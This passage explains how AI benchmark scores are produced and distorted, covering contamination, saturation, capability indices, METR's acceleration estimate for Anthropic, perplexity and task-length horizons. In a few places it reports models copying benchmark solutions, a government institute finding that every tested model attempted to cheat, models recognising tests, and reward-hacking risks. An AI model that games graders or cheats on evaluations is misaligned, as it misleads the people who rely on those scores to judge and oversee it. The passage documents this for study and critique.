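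A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.3)^k, which is 83% for five attempts. An evaluator can honestly report either 30% or 83%. The higher number is relevant if users can easily recognise a correct answer, for instance by running a program, but misleading if they can't.

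Requiring a model to succeed on every attempt has the opposite effect. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would pass only 43% of the time if it had to succeed on all eight attempts. This helps explain why the models in the accounting study did so badly when Benchek and colleagues counted only tasks that a model got entirely right on every attempt.

Most developers reported an average over several runs of SWE-bench Verified. Google used ten runs for Gemini 3, while Anthropic used five for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* lists these differences among the changes that make scores hard to compare, but they do little harm, because averaging more runs makes a score steadier without tending to raise it. Majority voting, in which the model answers the same question many times and the evaluator submits the most common answer,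 does tend to raise the score. The most common answer can be right even if the model gives it less than half the time. OpenAI's AIME results used 64 answers per question for o1 and eight for o3. A voted score describes a system that costs many times as much to run as one that answers once, and a reader who sees only the score won't know this.

### Grading

Computers do most of the grading. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score. The answer must be identical to the reference answer, so a model can lose marks for format alone. About 17% used a second language model as a judge. A judge handles unusual wording better but can be too harsh or too lenient, and changing the judge can change the score noticeably.

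Graders can also be too lenient, as OpenAI discovered with SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it recommended next. SWE-Bench Pro comes from the data company Scale AI and has longer and more realistic programming tasks. One day after OpenAI's announcement, an outsider argued in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that the replacement was no improvement. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

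OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a check of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents examined these and a researcher made the final decision, while five engineers separately reviewed each task. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Many tests were again too strict. But the engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

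Errors in both directions don't simply cancel out. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. The model may have passed lenient tests, guessed unstated requirements, or memorized the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

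### Averaging and sampling error

The last step is to average the results, and chance affects this average even if every earlier step went well. Another set of equally difficult questions would have given a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model gets 90% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond right, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 86% to 94%.

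The difference between two models is even less certain, because both scores vary. If both are near 90%, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, and one model has to lead by about 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. This threshold is somewhat too cautious, because the two models answer the same questions and an easy set tends to help both. Evaluators who compare the answers question by question can detect smaller differences.

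Evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results, according to Epoch. This evens out variation in the model's answers between runs, but it doesn't remove the luck in which 198 questions were chosen. The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, but only 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling even in part. Just 16% reported uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models. Many published claims that one model beats another may therefore rest on differences that chance could explain.

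### Contamination

Contamination usually raises scores, because a model that has seen a question and its answer in training may not need to work the answer out. In the simplest case, a model has memorised a share c of the answers and gets all of those right, and on the rest it has its true accuracy p. Its observed score is then

c + (1 − c)p

If a model has memorised 20% of a benchmark's answers and its true accuracy is 60%, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. Memorising a fraction c of the answers adds c(1 − p) to the score of a model with true accuracy p, so the same amount of memorising helps a weak model more than a strong one. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would gain only two points from memorising 20% of the answers.

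SWE-bench Verified was especially likely to appear in training data, since both its problems and their solutions come from public projects that AI developers use for training. OpenAI first became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning identified roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

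OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three leading models about each task for up to 15 turns, and used further models to judge whether the answers showed real knowledge or GPT-5 had given too much away. All three could reproduce known fixes or other details of certain tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task after being shown a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem and its solution when given only the task's identification number.

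This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many each model could reproduce, so c remains unknown. The 31 nearly impossible tasks give a rough idea of how much exposure could have raised scores. They make up 6% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, though the models may have solved some of them by guessing well from the surrounding code. OpenAI's conclusion that further gains mostly reflected exposure to the benchmark is plausible for scores around 80%, where few sound tasks remained unsolved. The same conclusion doesn't follow for the much larger earlier gains, and OpenAI itself says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress when it was new.

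Epoch still runs the benchmark, on 484 tasks, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed".

### Goodhart's law

Contamination can be accidental, but scores can also lose their meaning because people are trying to raise them. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." A benchmark is informative as long as the easiest way to score well is to have the ability it tests. Once a high score brings customers and investment, developers look for other ways to get one.

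The most direct distortion is training aimed at the test. A developer can produce thousands of practice problems in the style of a benchmark without copying a question from it, and the model's score will rise more than its general ability. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, a talk by Heiner (2026), describes what users call "benchmaxxing", in which a developer releases a model with impressive charts and the model then disappoints the people who try it. This can happen without anyone intending it because, as Bean and colleagues note, when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, the techniques that survive will be those that suit it.

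One way to detect both memorising and training aimed at the test is to write new questions as similar as possible to the old ones. In an early case, other researchers wrote a set called GSM1k to match GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems from 2021. Performance dropped significantly on new questions of this kind, which Bean and colleagues consider a likely sign of contamination. If a model scores 68% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones, the formula above gives a memorised share of 20%. But the new questions might be harder, and a model that has practised the style of the old ones will show the same drop without having memorised any.

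Companies also choose which results to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond, were common, but a customer comparing two companies' announcements would often have found little overlap.

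Baack and colleagues looked at announcements but not the longer technical documents, where companies may report more. A developer may also cite an unusual benchmark because its model does something unusual. The study's numbers therefore don't prove that companies hide bad results. But choosing which scores to publish can mislead readers even when every published score is accurate. Suppose a developer compares its new model with an equally good rival on ten benchmarks, each with a standard error of 3 points for the difference. On average, the new model will lead by about 4.6 points on the benchmark most favourable to it.

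The scores that developers do publish seem to be mostly accurate. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA results with its own runs and reports that the two match on GPQA Diamond. The comparison had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so it could have missed exaggerations of a few points.

Models may also recognise that they are taking a test or exploit weaknesses in the grader. According to *The Automated Understudy*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it.

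### Saturation

Even a sound benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once the best ones all score near the maximum. This saturation makes progress look slower than it is, because models can keep improving while their scores barely move. Researchers then usually publish a harder version. The newsletter essay *BYOB* traces several of these replacements. Progress on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, flattened after GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and a harder version followed in 2024. When BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced BIG-Bench Hard in 2025, the best general-purpose model scored only 23.9%. A chart that combined scores from the two versions would wrongly show a sharp drop in ability.

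Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. For each of 60 text-based benchmarks, they divided the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation.

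That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions in the formula with its square root, so they treat a test with 198 questions as if it had 14. If the top models score near 90% on such a test, a gap of 6.5 points between first and fifth counts as high saturation, although the ordinary formula would make it statistically significant. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed, so the comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

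The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models tie at 30% counts as saturated, even though none of them has mastered the task. But if the benchmark is valid and the scores are high, a high index may simply mean that the models have learned to do the task.

Akhtar and colleagues found that 55% of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions private seemed to make no difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to conclude that it doesn't help.

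### Whether rankings survive

Benchmarks have been useful despite these faults. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies them, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He argues that benchmarks can rank models correctly even when the scores themselves are unreliable. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) also sets out the critics' case at length, including Goodhart's law and the many reasons why results don't carry over to the real world.

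The main evidence comes from ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures on which a neural network's 2012 win set off the modern AI boom. Models that did better on ImageNet tended to do better on other sets of pictures. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web data that was as different from ImageNet as they could make it except in size, and trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. Hardt's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, whereas accuracy figures generally don't carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt's group acknowledges in the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that nobody fully understands why rankings survive when researchers have reused a benchmark so heavily.

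Benchmark scores still rank models correctly when a distortion affects all of them alike. Harder questions lower every model's score, and if two models have memorised the same share of the answers, the better one still scores higher, though by a smaller margin. Unequal distortions can reverse the order. Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 65% and has memorised 10% of a test, and another has a true accuracy of 60% and has memorised 30%. The better model scores 68.5% and the worse one 72%.

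That makes ImageNot a less reassuring precedent for language models. There, every design learned from the same data, so none had an advantage in preparation. Language model developers choose their own training data, mostly keep it secret, and differ in how much they optimize for particular tests. They also use different scaffolds, and Epoch measured scaffold effects large enough to reorder models 10 points apart.

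Chance can also affect which model scores higher, but only when the models are close in accuracy. On a test of 198 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 88% will outscore one with 90% about a quarter of the time, if their errors are independent. With true accuracies of 80% and 90%, this happens well under 1% of the time. User-vote leaderboards have the same weakness at the top. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes one where removing two of 57,477 votes changed the leader.

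The Japanese financial exams support Hardt's claim within a single field, since the ranking hardly changed when Sugiura and colleagues gave the models tools. Rankings are less stable across fields. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra swapped places between those exams and a benchmark of computer tasks. Both rankings may be correct, because the two tests measure different abilities.

Even a reliable ranking can't support the claims about size and speed that Lewis warned about. It also doesn't show how close a model is to human ability, even if the ranking includes people. Hardt's case for rankings rests on comparisons between machines, and the critics he describes in his book warn that test scores are especially deceptive when they compare machines with humans.

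## Combining many benchmarks into one measure of capability

Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra swapped places between two tests, but such reversals are unusual. A model that beats another on science questions will usually beat it at programming and competition mathematics too. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes benchmark scores as highly correlated, even across domains that look unrelated. A statistician can therefore replace a long table of results with one number per model and lose little information.

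A single combined score could also get around saturation. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. The much later o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles. Neither test can compare all four models, but a scale that combined many tests of different difficulty might.

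### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of results. Here the test-takers are models, and each whole benchmark is treated much like a single exam question. The central equation is

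score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

On a benchmark with α = 1, a model whose capability is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores σ(−1), or 27%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one 2 units above it scores 88%. The same curve also converts scores back into capabilities, so a model that scores 88% is 3 units more capable than one that scores 27%. On a benchmark with α = 2, a model only 1 unit above the difficulty scores 88%. Benchmarks with a high α therefore go from nearly impossible to nearly saturated over a small range of capability.

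Models that take both an old test and a new one put both tests on the same scale. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0, and both tests have α = 1. Model A scores 88% on the old test, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be 3. Model B came out later and never took the old test, but it scores 50% on the new one. Its capability is therefore 3, and it would have scored about 95% on the old test.

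Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Real scores don't fit the equation exactly, so they used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. The equation doesn't include dates or computing power, so the method doesn't assume that models improve over time. The estimated capability of the best models still rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67).

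The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. The predicted scores would stay the same if 10 were added to every capability and difficulty, or if every capability and difficulty were doubled and every α halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch later chose different conventions for the published index, on which GPT-5 scores 150, as Lewis points out.

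One number per model predicts scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues regard these differences as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on tasks with images.

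The index has most of the faults of its component benchmarks. Many of its scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. Ho and colleagues also think the method probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are. Few models score well on these yet, so nearly all the results lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

### Why scores rise together

Human abilities also tend to be correlated, and most psychologists summarise that pattern with a general factor of intelligence, which IQ scores estimate. AI systems might likewise have some general ability that helps with almost every task, which the ECI would roughly measure. Epoch AI suggests one candidate, the length of text over which a model can reason coherently.

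Epoch AI also offers a more mundane explanation for why scores rise together. Companies want every new model to look better at everything, so before each release they may buy training data for law, chemistry and spreadsheets, and improve each domain separately. In that case, a high ECI would be little evidence of how well the model would do on a task that no developer had worked on.

Testing models on tasks that developers haven't trained for could distinguish between the two explanations. If companies improve models one domain at a time, scores on these tasks should stay low while the index rises. If there is a general ability, those scores should rise too. A cleaner experiment would be for a developer to train a model further in a single domain and check whether its scores in others improved.

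There is some evidence so far for a general ability. Models have improved on Epoch AI's benchmark of puzzles from a secret game, although their developers probably never trained them on that game. On MirrorCode, where models write large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones. But puzzles and programming are close to what developers do train for. Epoch AI considers it much less clear how far improvement extends to tasks further from that training, especially those where a computer can't easily check the answer. It also has models play a long strategy board game repeatedly, and they have learned little, if anything, from doing so. Claude and Gemini models also specialise, which suggests that work on particular domains explains at least part of the scores.

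Model size might also produce the correlation. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, so the common factor is age, not an ability. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that something similar happens when researchers analyse language models with the statistical tools that psychologists use for people. Those tools usually find one dominant factor behind the scores, which Kearns found was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the values inside a model that training adjusts.

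Computer scientists had made a different mistake by treating every variation in benchmark scores as a real difference in capability. They knew that performance improves predictably with model size and used this to forecast scores. But some of the variation comes from bad answer keys or chance, so the capabilities they extracted fitted the known benchmarks too closely and were hard to interpret.

Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In Kearns's model, a language model's size influences its capabilities, which influence its scores, and each score also contains measurement error. Kearns tested it on a large set of public leaderboard results for the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The dominant factor disappeared, and the structured model predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately than the computer scientists' method.

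These results make the correlation between benchmark scores weaker evidence for a general ability, because a mixture of small and large models would produce a dominant factor even without one. Larger models may still be better at many things because they have more general ability. Researchers can learn more by examining which models do better than their size predicts, and on which tasks. This is difficult for the leading commercial models because their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

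### Whether an index can show acceleration

An index may rank models well and still be a poor measure of how fast they are improving. The type of scale determines which calculations are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length does, so 20 metres is twice as long as 10 metres.

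The claim that AI progress is accelerating requires an interval scale, because it compares the size of one year's gain with the size of the next. The claim that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. The ECI's zero is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean that a model is 50% more capable than one scoring 100. The ECI's unit is also arbitrary, but this does not affect claims about acceleration, because a different unit would change both years' gains in the same proportion.

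Lewis doubts that the ECI is even an interval scale, because its intervals depend on the assumed curve. With α = 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. These two improvements are equal only because the assumed curve is logistic, and other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well.

The choice of curve can affect whether progress seems to be speeding up. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark one year, 88% the next and 99% the year after. On the logistic curve, the first gain is 2 units and the second is about 2.6, so progress appears to be accelerating. Statisticians sometimes use a curve based on the normal distribution instead, which makes the second gain about 2% smaller than the first.

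Lewis regards this as the smaller of two problems. An index draws on many benchmarks, so a different curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models without changing the broad picture much. Lewis also found that a model's ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with its rank among the models. That is reassuring about the choice of curve, but rank would be a bad measure of speed. A company that released an improvement in a hundred small steps, rather than as one big upgrade, would raise the top rank by a hundred instead of one.

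The larger problem is that designers choose the difficulty of benchmarks to suit current models. A benchmark on which all current models score 0%, or all score 100%, can't distinguish between them, so designers write tasks that will separate this year's models and perhaps next year's. If progress slows and the leading models become more alike, designers may respond with tests that pick up finer differences, which would leave the models' scores as spread out as before.

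The steepness α is supposed to correct for this. A test that separates very similar models gets a high α, so a wide gap in scores counts as a small gap in capability. But the correction works only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched, and benchmarks with faulty tasks don't. A model that solved every SWE-bench Verified task as described would have scored only about 84%, by the rough estimate from OpenAI's audit. With α = 1, the equation would place that model 1.7 units above the benchmark, however capable it was. Lewis notes that without the assumption of a common curve, the data establish only the order of the models.

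Better analysis of the trend can't remove this difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several trends, including a straight line, a line with a bend, a quadratic curve and an exponential one. This is a good way to find out whether an index has accelerated. Ho and colleagues also report that, in simulated data, their method reliably detected a doubling of speed within two or three months. But simulated data can't establish whether real benchmarks follow the assumed curve. The shape of the trend also depends on the measure. The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line, while the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, has grown exponentially.

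Some useful claims about speed need only an ordering of capability levels and the dates when models reach them, so Lewis's description of the argument as a "counsel of despair" seems too gloomy. If one company's model reaches a certain level in March and a rival's reaches it in September, the rival is six months behind, however the scale is stretched. A limit on development agreed between companies would also need only an ordering.

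### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given METR unusual access to its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews.

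METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall judgement was that the speed-up on well-specified tasks was around two times, though it said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

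The confidence interval reflects only chance variation under one set of analysis choices. When METR tried other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and a factor of 1.1 is hardly an acceleration. The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise improvement at the old rate. An earlier estimate from Anthropic rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added models that the company hadn't released.

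Lewis's argument applies to this number. Taking the ratio of two rates cancels out AECI's arbitrary unit, but it doesn't correct for a scale that is stretched in places. If Anthropic had really improved at a constant pace, a gain that counts as 1 point lower on the scale would have to count as 1.9 points near the top. Lewis's argument doesn't show that such a large distortion is likely, and a scale compressed at the top would make any acceleration look smaller. Some caution is still warranted, because unreleased models are probably better than the ones benchmark designers had in mind. Many of these models' scores may therefore lie near the top of the curve, where its exact shape matters most.

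If AECI were simply stretched at the top, every developer's progress should appear to speed up when its models reach that part of the scale. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This suggests that some of the speed-up is specific to Anthropic, although Anthropic's internal models may also be the only ones that have reached the stretched part.

METR gave two possible reasons for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a less reliable guide to capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the earlier Mythos Preview model, raised nearly the opposite concern, that Anthropic may optimize for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate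 its index.

Other limits would remain whatever scale was used. AECI covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and METR acknowledged that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, an ordinary year would look fast by comparison.

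Outsiders can't settle most of these questions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

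METR took no payment from Anthropic and criticised the company's public risk report for understating the acceleration, so there is little reason to think it was repeating the company's view. It is fairly safe to conclude that Anthropic's benchmark results improved faster after October 2025 than before. It is much less certain that improvement in its models' abilities sped up by a factor of 1.9.

AECI measures the models and not the work that produced them, so it can't show what caused the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't responsible, and guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People who answer a quick poll are guessing, and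 a twelvefold gain in individual productivity doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Any index built from benchmarks depends on the people who write them. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a shared measure that avoids this problem, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and to cross each one only when they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

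Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Later training, especially reinforcement learning, rewards it for solving problems and behaving as a useful assistant. Researchers measure perplexity after pretraining, on text that the model hasn't seen, and usually report its logarithm:

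log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln P(token i | all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this average the pretraining loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. If it always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be e^0.69, or about 2.

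To judge its pretraining, OpenAI now relies most on the loss measured on its internal computer code. That loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki writes that when it reached about 0.76, the company's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Across these three losses, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

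The loss fell unevenly. Mowshowitz points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's curve shows a steep acceleration in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to help from AI. The curve is a useful comparison with METR's finding because it doesn't depend on benchmark designers, although it concerns a different company.

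The long flat stretch is also the best evidence against using perplexity alone. Models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, mostly because of better training after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection when he replied to Pachocki in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures that he cited for four OpenAI models:

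| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Lewis's criticism of such indices does not undermine Kaplan's argument, because the argument depends only on the order of the models, not on the size of the gaps between their scores.

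Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses advances made after pretraining. He argues that pretraining creates abilities which later training brings out, so a lower loss is an early sign of abilities that may follow. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that the newest internal model in Anthropic's published data has a much lower loss and a clear jump in capability over Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. But Mowshowitz doubts that loss and mathematical results are as closely linked as Pachocki implies, since nearly everything about the models improved over the same period.

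Kaplan also expects Goodhart's law to apply if loss becomes a target. Limiting only loss could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to chase scores. He would rather combine several safeguards, including capability indices measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and independent auditors inside the companies.

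Comparing losses between companies' models is harder still because companies divide text into tokens differently. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens tends to raise it. Suppose the values of −ln P for a file add up to 900. The loss is 0.90 if the file has 1,000 tokens and about 0.95 if it has 950, even though the model predicts the file equally well. That difference is more than half the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

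This may even affect OpenAI's own curve. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, given how little text OpenAI held back for testing.

Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation text with OpenAI's tokenizer. Its loss was 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said that companies might need to report bits per byte instead, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes rather than in tokens. They would also need common evaluation text. Until then, according to Kaplan, readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but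 not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Even a perfectly standardised loss would have the scale problem, because it measures prediction in definite units but nobody knows how much ability a given reduction brings. Some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, so the lowest achievable loss is above 0, but its value is unknown. Pachocki expects improvements in loss to get smaller as models approach that minimum, while each improvement brings a larger gain in intelligence. He predicts further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

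## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it can complete

METR, the non-profit that examined Anthropic's pace of improvement, measures AI models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Working time is a more familiar unit than pretraining loss, since anyone who has had a job knows the difference between a five-minute task and a five-hour one. METR plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls the result the most famous chart in AI.

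METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's five-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. When AI agents (models working through many steps in a scaffold) complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives two examples. Training a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, takes a person about 45 minutes. Training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours. Each task has to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, but debugging a complex system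 can be a long task when each fix reveals a new problem.

METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

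To test a model, METR chooses a scaffold and adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and σ is the same logistic function that Epoch AI uses in its index. β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part inside the brackets is 0 and the predicted success rate is 50%. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of task length changes the part inside the brackets by the same amount, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

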